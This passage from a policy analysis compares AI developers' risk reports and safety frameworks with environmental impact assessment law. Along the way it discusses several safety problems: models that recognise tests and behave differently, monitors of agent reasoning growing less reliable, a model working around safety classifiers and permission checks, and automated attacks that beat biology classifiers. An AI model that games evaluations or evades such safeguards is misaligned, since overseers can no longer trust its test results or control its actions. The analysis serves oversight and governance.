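The Code does require estimates of this kind. Under Measure 3.4, companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk and include the result in the Model Report. Samwald and colleagues accept several formats, including a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, or a simple label such as "moderate" or "critical".

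A label such as "moderate" satisfies the Code, but an authority can do much less with it than with a numerical estimate. The authority cannot add two "moderate" risks together or tell whether a new safeguard has halved one of them. A range as wide as 0.1 to 5 per cent would at least show how unsure the company was.

Anthropic's August risk report also includes an argument about the likelihood of harm from misalignment, divided into eight claims that are each supported separately. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This structure helps because a critic can challenge a particular claim instead of the whole conclusion.

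"Very unlikely" still covers a wide range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for comparison, uses the term for probabilities of up to 10 per cent. Suppose safeguards would prevent 60 per cent of the catastrophes that hidden misalignment could cause. If the chance of such a catastrophe without safeguards were 2 per cent, the remaining risk would be 0.8 per cent. If it were 10 per cent, the remaining risk would be 4 per cent. Both starting figures would count as "very unlikely", but a government might accept a remaining risk of 0.8 per cent and reject one of 4 per cent.

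Anthropic's overall risk rating rose during 2026. In June, the company rated the alignment risk for Mythos 5 as "very low", though the card's summary first said "low" and was corrected later that month. By September, following the August risk report, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low". It said it was less certain than before because of recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The November rating for Mythos 5.2 remained "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

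Raising the rating because of uncertainty was sensible. An engineer who finds an unexplained crack in a dam should also revise the estimated risk before knowing the cause. But outsiders cannot tell from the two labels how much the estimate changed. Going from "very low" to "low" could mean an increase of a fifth or a factor of ten.

### Risk across five more releases

The directive requires an assessment report to cover the cumulative effects of a project and others, whoever owns them, while a system card covers one release. Anthropic's risk reports cover several of the company's models together, including some it has not released, but they do not assess the combined risk from all companies' models.

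The total matters because small increases add up. In the invented baseline figures, the yearly chance of a certain harm was 1.0 per cent without AI and 1.5 per cent with the models already on sale. If five more models appear, perhaps from five companies, and each adds 0.1 percentage points, the chance rises to 2.0 per cent.

| Release | Yearly chance after release | Added by this release | Added in total since the world without AI |
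|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Second | 1.7% | 0.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Third | 1.8% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Fourth | 1.9% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |

Every release stays within the 0.2-point limit used earlier. After the fifth, the yearly chance is 2.0 per cent, twice what it was without AI. If it stays there, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is about 18 per cent, compared with just under 10 per cent at the original rate.

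A limit on total risk would catch this. With a ceiling of 0.75 points above the world without AI, the third release would fail. Its developer could fairly complain that its model adds no more risk than either of the two before it. To address the same problem in river pollution, US regulators can set a total daily load and divide it among the factories and towns that discharge into the river, so that the burden does not all fall on whoever arrives last. No public body has set such a limit for AI, and total risk would be hard to measure.

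Adding up the risks of individual models may also give the wrong total. Five models with nearly the same abilities might pose little more risk than one, since an attacker needs only one. Models with different strengths might pose more risk together than the sum of their separate risks, for instance if one plans an attack well and another writes the code it needs. An assessor would have to decide which pattern fits each risk, which requires knowledge of several companies' models.

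The Code gives the AI Office some of what it would need to add up the same risk across many models. In the Model Report, a company must include information that helps the Office understand whether the model materially changes the wider "systemic risk landscape". The examples from Samwald and colleagues are mostly technical, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient. The Code also requires a judgement on a model's "overall systemic risk", but this combines only the different risks from that one model. The Office receives Model Reports from every company that signs, so it is better placed than any one of them to add up a risk across models, though the Code contains no instruction to do so.

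A company can also miss small increases in risk when it compares a new model with a reference model. The Code requires the reference model to have gone through a full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. This makes a long chain of such comparisons less likely, but each full assessment still covers only one model.

### Methods and uncertainties

Espoo requires the report to explain the methods of prediction and the gaps in knowledge. Annex IV similarly requires the evidence behind the forecasts, any difficulties in compiling it and the main uncertainties. The AI documents meet these requirements better than they meet most of the others.

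The Code (Samwald et al.) requires companies to include in the Model Report all evaluation results that help to explain the systemic risks. They must also describe how they ran and scored each test and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that an official can read actual answers as well as average scores. The tests must be accurate in their own setting, reproducible by others and a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.

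Companies must then leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. When they set it, they must consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past. This requires someone to check old predictions, a useful step that many EIAs lack.

The timing of the Model Report is a problem because officials might receive the detailed results and methods three weeks after the model's public release. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any changes to the risk landscape.

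Anthropic discloses many uncertainties in its public documents. In the limitations section of its August risk report, it considers whether its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and whether important abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. In the November card, it reported that teams in the biology exercise had trouble with the software around the model. That could have lowered their scores, and an attacker with better software might do better.

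Listing an uncertainty is easier than working out its effect on the conclusion. If software problems could have lowered the teams' scores by one point out of ten, the effect might not matter, but a four-point reduction might. An engineer estimating the height of a flood would repeat the calculation with different rainfall figures and report how much the estimate changed. AI developers seldom do this for their overall ratings, and using words like "low" makes it harder.

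### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The uncertainty this creates affects nearly all the others in the August report, because a safety test is useful only if the model's behaviour in the test reliably predicts its behaviour afterwards.

Environmental regulators have faced this problem with cars. In 2015, US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected the official emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote for that purpose. In either case, the tests can underestimate the effects in real use.

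Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1 per cent of real tasks, but in only 0.1 per cent of tasks it recognises as tests. Evaluators run 10,000 tests, and the model recognises 90 per cent of them. They would expect about nine failures in the 9,000 recognised tests and ten in the other 1,000. From the total of 19, they would estimate a failure rate of 0.19 per cent, about a fifth of the true rate.

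If the evaluators can tell which tests the model recognised, they can get the right answer by looking only at the rest. This becomes harder as the model recognises more tests, because fewer are left to look at. If it recognises 99 per cent of 10,000 tests, only 100 remain, and the chance that none of them would show a failure is better than one in three.

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognition does not affect the prediction. But a model that recognises a test might behave more safely than it would in real use, or it might take more risks because it treats the setting as unreal. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

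Anthropic measures how often recognition of a test seems to matter. Investigators examine the model's internal states in transcripts of an automated audit, and another model scores the transcripts. A high score means that recognition appears to have influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 received a high score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses these figures and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

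The objection is strong. The figure of 43 per cent is a reason to trust the audit less, but readers cannot correct the results without knowing the size and direction of the change. Researchers could run matched pairs of tasks, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and publish the difference. They could also suppress the model's internal signs of recognition and see what it does, although this may disturb the model in other ways.

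OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Besides running its standard tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour. Evidence from ordinary work is valuable because the model has less reason to think it is being tested, but by then the model is already doing real tasks and can cause real harm.

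Monitoring, the second source of evidence, is also becoming less reliable. A monitor, often another AI model, reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text it produces while planning them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that these checks matter because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. AISI had an incident of its own during testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the institute's pre-release tests of models, many of the properties that make monitoring work were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A company that trusts its tests less would normally rely more on monitoring, so if both are getting worse, it should widen the uncertainty in its risk estimate.

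The Code addresses part of this problem. Samwald and colleagues list a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk, and companies must use techniques that make the model less likely to deceive its testers. They must also update the Model Report if new developments make the tests a materially less reliable guide to the real world. An EIA for a dam doesn't need such a rule because measuring a river's flow does not change it.

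### Rating for the prediction of effects

| Question | Effects and significance | Cumulative effects | Methods and uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the content there?** | Partly supplied: the documents cover a few severe risks, and estimates of likelihood may be only a label | Partly supplied: a risk report can cover one company's models together, but nobody has to add up the risk across companies | Supplied: companies describe their tests and main uncertainties, though often without showing how these affect the rating |
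| **Does it come before the decision?** | Partly supplied: the estimates precede release but not training | Partly supplied: any comparison with earlier models comes after training | Partly supplied: most tests need a trained model, and the AI Office may receive the details after release |
| **Who receives it?** | Partly supplied: the AI Office receives the estimates, while the public depends on what each company publishes | Partly supplied: the public can read Anthropic's risk reports, but no authority receives a total for all companies | Partly supplied: the AI Office receives the full results, and the public receives a selection |

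## Mitigation measures and monitoring after the decision

When an assessor finds that a project would cause significant harm, Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011) requires the assessment report to describe how the developer will avoid, prevent or reduce the harm and, if possible, offset it. A road builder could avoid a marsh by choosing another route, keep polluted runoff out of it with sealed drains, or offset its loss by creating a new marsh elsewhere. Annex IV adds that the report must explain how far each measure helps. An authority told that a barrier would lower the noise at the nearest houses from 68 to 60 decibels can judge whether 60 is acceptable.

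Article 8a requires the consent to list the measures together with any environmental conditions, and member states must ensure that the developer carries them out. If the road builder later wants to leave out the noise barrier, that change may need its own screening, because Annex II includes changes to authorised projects that could do significant harm.

### Safeguards and the thresholds that trigger them

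Safeguards against misuse mostly work between the user and the model. Anthropic relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the safeguards caught. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

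Security measures protect the model's weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model without any classifier. Companies often describe this protection on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Security at level 4 should withstand most routine operations by the most capable states. Google DeepMind recommends a level on this scale for each of its Critical Capability Levels.

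Access rules determine who may use a model with fewer filters. Anthropic's May 2025 report explained that its staff check an organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security before granting an exemption.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, links safeguards to four thresholds. "ASL-3" in the table is the company's name for the protections it introduced in May 2025.

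| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3: classifiers, vetted exemptions, attack testing and security controls | A strong argument that misuse or theft will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
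| A substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | ASL-3 protections across more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Reports on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
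| Automated research | Security research, complete internal records, alignment assessments and stronger attack testing | The same kind of argument, extended to leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The table shows what each threshold triggers, as a list of consent conditions would. But no entry gives the size of the reduction, as the drop from 68 to 60 decibels does.

Offsetting is rare in these documents. The closest example may be Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives cyber defenders access to its strongest models so that they can secure important software. Their fixes could offset some of the added risk when attackers get similar models, much as creating a wetland can compensate for destroying another. An assessment report would have to estimate how much of that risk the fixes offset.

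An authority can also set the order of work, for example by requiring a dam builder to finish a fish pass before filling the reservoir. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals last updated in October 2026, uses calendar dates instead. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, but the target date for its broad programme of security improvements is 1 July. The capability could therefore arrive several months before those improvements are complete.

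### One risk in Fable 5.2, from threshold to residual risk

The steps from a threshold to residual risk (the risk left after mitigation) are easiest to follow for AI help with known biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1, the first threshold in the table. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that Anthropic already treats several models as having passed CB-1, so its assessments concentrate on the second threshold. Mythos 5.2 stayed below that second threshold.

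Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew that this would frustrate legitimate users but thought that misuse could be catastrophic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85 per cent while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 followed in September with "the same biological safeguards" as Fable 5, but the card's summary does not specify whether these were the original June safeguards or the August ones. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 describes its biology safeguards as "strong".

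The 85 per cent figure measures how much less often the filter interrupts people. An assessor would also need to know what share of dangerous requests the filter stopped before and after the change. If the company removed only false alarms, it lost no protection, but the number of blocks alone is not enough to establish that.

Attack tests provide some of the missing evidence. Between 20 April and 11 September, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for defeating its biological classifiers. It then tried an automated attacker on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

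Anthropic reported this result as a completed testing goal. It shows that the company can find weaknesses quickly, but not that the classifiers are hard to defeat. If anything, the better attacks suggest that the human contests had made the classifiers look stronger than they were. The roadmap doesn't include a success rate for the attacks, and Anthropic declines to guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers because they keep adapting.

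The last step is to analyse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation. Version 3.4 requires each Risk Report to do this in absolute terms for every threat. The hypothetical attack from the previous section shows why the missing success rate matters. With twenty groups trying each year and no safeguards, the model adds 0.08 expected attacks a year. If the classifiers keep 90 per cent of the groups from getting useful help, the model adds 0.008. If they stop only half, it adds 0.04, five times as much, yet a company could call the safeguards "strong" in either case.

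| Step | What Anthropic documents | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The tests and the finding that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities | That the model is still below CB-2, without a score that would change the finding |
| Safeguard | The kinds of filter and vetting, and the August change | That the remaining blocks cover the dangerous requests |
| Effectiveness | The number, length and relative results of attack tests | That the safeguards are strong |
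| Residual risk | The reasoning behind a rating | The size of the risk, as a word such as "low" |

### Eleven months with the filters off

Any estimate of residual risk assumes that the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

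A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer received the traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out the people the CB-1 threshold concerns. Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got a job testing its models for weaknesses.

Anthropic later searched every message the contractors had sent using Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack tests. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the attack tests and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that other, similar problems had become more likely.

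The search is reassuring about the harm done, if an AI model can be trusted to recognise dangerous biology in 133 million exchanges. The earlier assessments are less reassuring, because attack tests on the public product could not have revealed the gap. In the invented example, if one of the twenty groups had used an unfiltered channel while the classifiers stopped 90 per cent of the other nineteen, the model would have added almost 0.012 expected attacks a year instead of 0.008. Power station regulators handle the same problem by checking that a chimney's filter is switched on, as well as how much soot it catches in a test.

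### Consent conditions and company commitments

A consent condition binds the project developer because a public authority sets it and can enforce it. The promises in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy vary in strength. The company expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do, but says it cannot commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the industry. It describes the roadmap's targets as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade itself on them. It promises either to maintain safeguards as described in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report.

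Under the last promise, Anthropic can satisfy its commitment by disclosing a change, although it also says that lasting changes should not significantly increase the risk. Disclosure would not satisfy a consent condition. A dam operator who closed the bypass channel in March and disclosed it in August would have broken the condition for five months. Anthropic did not need an authority's agreement to make the August change to its biology filters, which may well have been a sensible correction.

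Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes. These rules prevent unannounced revisions, but everyone involved belongs to the company's own structure.

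Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its published framework violates the law and risks a civil penalty. The developer may still change the framework, but it must publish any material modification, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that lowered a requirement on 1 March could therefore wait until 31 March to publish the change and its reasons, and remain within the law if it had followed the rest of the framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

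A company's best-known safety framework may not be the one with legal force. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under California's Senate Bill 53 and the Code. Breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore not automatically violate the Californian law unless the compliance framework contained the same promise.

The Code puts more emphasis on having companies explain their changes to an authority. Each new version of a company's Framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why it changed. The company must send the update to the AI Office within five business days. It must also assess its Framework at least every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework has become inadequate or that the company is not following it. The assessment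 covers whether the measures still suit the risks and whether the company has followed them. It also gives the reasons for any lapse and a plan to prevent another.

The company must update the Model Report for an individual model when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is the company's own change to the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. This is close to the EIA rule on altering an authorised project, except that the company itself decides whether its case has weakened enough to need an update. Under EIA, an authority can decide whether a change to a road project needs assessment.

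### Framework revisions in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main revisions by the three companies.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Recommended security levels; an approach to models that deceive their developers | Adoption of measures may depend on other companies |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources | The promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
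| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Reports on safeguards as well as on capabilities | Persuasion as a tracked risk; requirements may relax if a rival's do |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | No major addition | Protection of the weights against sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews for some internal use | No major reduction |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports, the roadmap and external review | The commitment to pause without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do |
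| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | No major addition | A higher bar for new biological and chemical weapons |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Disclosure of every redaction | Unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees, no longer for all staff with regular clearance |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it considered usage policies and investigations of misuse better suited to that risk than capability thresholds. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. OpenAI's main tightening in 2026 was a safety review before each stage of a model's life, which it set out in a separate document.

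The most important change is in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which ended the unconditional rule that the company must have the required safeguards before proceeding. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The May 2025 version still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model above a threshold only with the required safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must still delay in certain situations that depend on its competitors, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

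Anthropic's reason was that rivals with weaker protections would set the pace if it paused alone. It wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. However, the change weakens a feature of the old policy that Anthropic still praises in its roadmap, where it says the policy was a "forcing function" that got the company to build its ASL-3 protections. A company has a stronger reason to meet a deadline if it has to stop after missing it than if it only has to report the delay.

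In return, Anthropic publishes much more under version 3.0, including the Risk Report that revealed the contractor gap. An authority would probably want both the binding rule and the reporting, since an EIA consent normally contains both conditions and monitoring.

Several other revisions came shortly before releases they affected. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard eight days before Anthropic launched its first model under that standard. The company argued that dangerous users were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal one. This is plausible for a single misuse, but one theft could give many people an unguarded copy.

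Anthropic raised its threshold for new weapons in version 3.3, two weeks before the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the change tracked the threat better. The Next Web reported that in August the company found its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. They might therefore have met the old one. Under EIA, the authority can adopt a new noise limit for a road, but the builder cannot.

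### Monitoring and incident reports

Under Article 7 of the Espoo Convention, if any of the states concerned asks for a post-project analysis, they decide together whether to carry one out. Its possible aims include checking that the developer has met the conditions of approval and that the mitigation works, managing effects that were uncertain at the time of the decision, and verifying past predictions for the benefit of later projects. If the analysis gives a state good reason to expect significant harm across the border, it must tell the other state immediately, and the two then consult on how to reduce the harm.

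The Code's nearest equivalent is post-market monitoring, which requires companies to gather information on whether a model's risks remain acceptable after release. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Companies must also update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

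Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report to the authorities |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

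The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, if a company learns on 1 March that thieves have copied a model's weights and resolves the matter on 1 May, its first report is due by 6 March and its final report by 30 June.

Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of model weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so the Californian authorities might never hear of the hypothetical theft under this rule. But a report of stolen weights is most useful to a regulator before anyone has been hurt.

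Events trigger both sets of rules, but an EIA authority can also decide in advance what the developer measures, such as the oxygen in a river every week. AI companies largely choose for themselves what to measure. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from fraud to biology. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Those models' safeguards may have deterred attackers, but the models had also been on sale for a shorter time, and the report can include only operations that Anthropic detected.

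Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored exchanges, which could still mean up to 100 cases per million. The rate also depends on what the company monitors, and it could not monitor the contractor traffic because that traffic left no log.

Anthropic widened its internal monitoring after models caused incidents in test environments run by outside companies. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending this monitoring to most other internal use of the company's frontier agents. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

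A follow-up letter on the website of US Representative Casar's office asked for the second time whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. It also asked whether they had collected network logs and who was supposed to review them. In an EIA, the authority could have decided before the tests began who would keep and check the records.

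### Checking past predictions

A project developer learns most from monitoring by comparing the results with the forecast. If a dam's report predicted that 700 salmon would remain after ten years and biologists count 500, the assessors of the next dam should know that the method was too optimistic. The Code's rule on safety margins depends on such comparisons.

Anthropic has come closest to publishing one. In February 2026 it rated a risk from its models as very low. In its August report it corrected the rating to low, because the earlier assessment had left out the contractor platforms. The company disclosed this omission and said it hoped other developers would look for the same gap. As of mid-August, The Next Web knew of no comparable disclosure by a rival.

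The correction, however, concerned an omission rather than a forecast that events had disproved. Version 3.4 requires each Risk Report to review changes in safeguards, missed goals and decisions about internal use since the last report, but it does not require the company to compare its earlier estimates with what happened. Outside criticism has also concentrated on the reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed the February report's argument, not later events, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research.

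The roadmap is a better record of plans because Anthropic logs each goal that it meets, postpones or retires. For example, it moved the deadline for one security project from May to September 2026. It later wrote that it had broadly achieved the goal, though without concentrating on physical security. It also acknowledged testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic could easily add a similar log for predictions.

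Ratings of catastrophic risk are hard to check directly. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 95 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent, so one such year hardly helps to tell the two apart. Companies could instead check predictions about more frequent events, such as how long a new classifier lasts before someone defeats it, or when a model reaches the next threshold. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it developed new evaluations after the failures of its model for long tasks.

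### Rating for mitigation and monitoring

| Question | Mitigation | Monitoring | Check of past predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the content there?** | Partly supplied: companies describe safeguards and tie them to thresholds, but seldom state how far each reduces the risk | Partly supplied: the rules fix deadlines for incidents, while companies largely choose what to measure | Partly supplied: Anthropic has corrected one rating, but its policy does not require it to compare forecasts with outcomes |
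| **Does it come before the decision?** | Partly supplied: safeguards precede release, but some protections against internal risks may follow the capability | Partly supplied: findings can inform later releases, though the contractor gap went unnoticed for 11 months | Partly supplied: Anthropic's correction preceded Fable 5.1 and 5.2 but followed Fable 5 |
| **Who receives it?** | Partly supplied: the AI Office receives the full description, and the public a redacted one | Partly supplied: authorities receive incident reports, while the public depends on voluntary disclosure | Partly supplied: the public can read Anthropic's correction, but companies need not publish such checks |

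## Notifying and consulting those affected

People whom a project could harm need to hear about it while the plans can still change. EIA law involves them in several ways. Publication makes a document available to anyone. Notification tells a particular state or group about a project and gives them time to respond. Consultation lets them respond and requires the decision-maker to consider what they say. AI developers publish a great deal and notify a few authorities, but they rarely consult anyone beyond a small group of testers and officials.

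### How the Espoo procedure works

The Espoo Convention sets out how the state of origin must involve an affected state. Its text appears in the Finnish Environment Institute's *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention* (2003). UNECE's fictional example of a barrage on the river Styx can illustrate the steps, with some dates added.

Fantasia must notify Arcadia as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. On 1 March it sends a notice describing the barrage, its possible effects across the border and the kind of decision Fantasia may take, and asks for a reply by 1 April. If Arcadia declines to take part or doesn't answer in time, the rest of the procedure does not apply. If it accepts, Fantasia sends more information and a timetable for comments. Fantasia can also ask for facts about the farmland and antiquities upstream, and Arcadia must supply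 what it can reasonably obtain.

In September, Fantasia sends Arcadia the assessment report. The two governments arrange for Arcadia's authorities and the people living near the river to read it and comment. These people must have the same opportunity to do so as Fantasia's own public, or an equivalent one. The governments then consult each other about alternatives, including building nothing, and about ways to reduce the harm. Fantasia still makes the decision and need not do what Arcadia asks, but it must take due account of the report, the comments and the consultation, and send Arcadia its reasons.

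If Arcadia received no notice and learnt of the barrage from a newspaper, it could still ask for enough information to discuss the risk. If the two states then disagreed about whether significant harm was likely, either could take the question to an inquiry commission. The Finnish Environment Institute recommends notifying neighbours even of projects that seem unlikely to harm them, because a neighbour might otherwise demand information after the assessment is over.

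The European Union's directive follows nearly the same order between member states and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. The public notice must identify the authority, the timetable and the possible decisions, including any draft. Afterwards the authority must explain how it dealt with the comments, especially those from the affected state. An Arcadian farmer who objected to the height of the water could therefore check whether the authority had considered the objection.

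### Craik on the duty to cooperate

The International Court of Justice gives notification and consultation a smaller role. According to the headnote on Open Casebook, its 2015 judgment on Costa Rica and Nicaragua puts the assessment first, and further duties follow if the assessment confirms a risk of significant harm. The Court found that Nicaragua had no duty under general international law to notify Costa Rica of its dredging, because the dredging needed no assessment. It had already found that Costa Rica failed to assess its road, so it did not decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua.

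Craik (2019), in *The Duty to Cooperate in the Customary Law of Environmental Impact Assessment*, argues that the Court's account is incomplete because it bases the duty to assess on the duty to prevent harm and ignores the duty to cooperate, which Craik considers equally well established. This makes EIA look like a technical exercise in which experts measure a risk and the government informs its neighbours if the risk is large enough. Craik regards notice and consultation as central, because they make a state deliberate with others and consider interests besides its own.

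The Court's sequence makes some sense, because a government that has not studied a project has little to tell anyone, and its neighbours could not cope with a notice about every minor project. Espoo avoids both problems, however, by listing the kinds of project that may need a notice and asking for only basic information at first. The Convention also supports Craik in a practical way, since the affected state often holds facts that the assessment needs. For example, Fantasia's engineers can calculate how far the river will rise, but they need Arcadia to tell them which fields its farmers could least do without.

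Knowledge is divided in much the same way in AI. A company can measure how quickly its model turns a software patch into an attack, while a health ministry is more likely to know how long its hospitals take to install patches. If Craik is right, a system card with flawless tests would still lack a central part of an EIA if nobody outside the company had been able to question its assumptions.

### Who learns what, and when

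The table combines the voluntary frameworks, the Code and California's Senate Bill 53.

| Reader | Before training | By release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Notice of a large planned run | The Framework and the full Model Report, though the report may come up to 15 business days late | Updated reports and serious incidents |
| Californian authorities | The published framework | The published transparency report, and summaries of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents |
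| The public | The published framework | A system card or transparency report; a summary of the Model Report in some cases | New versions of the framework and any voluntary reports |
| Other governments | What the public receives | The same, plus early access for a few testing institutes | What the public receives, plus any private briefings |

Unusually, California's law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Developers must send these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, so officials could receive one before a model is released. But the law does not let the office delay the release, and it exempts the summaries from public-records requests.

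The AI Office is the only reader in the table that can expect notice of a particular training run before it begins. The timing resembles that of Espoo's early notice, but here a company notifies its own supervisor, whereas Espoo requires one state to notify another. The Code does not provide for the Office to pass the notice on to governments outside the EU.

A system card only makes information public. Kenya's energy ministry can download the card of a model that is good at attacking power grids, but its developer has not told the ministry about the card or asked what equipment the grid uses. The developer also has no duty to answer if the ministry writes to it.

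### Outsiders' comments before a decision

OpenAI came close to allowing public comment in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It announced the model in February but withheld the full version over concerns about misuse, then released increasingly large versions until November. Researchers studied the smaller versions and debated the risks in the meantime, so outsiders had about nine months when they might have influenced the full release. But OpenAI had already trained the model and had no duty to respond to anyone.

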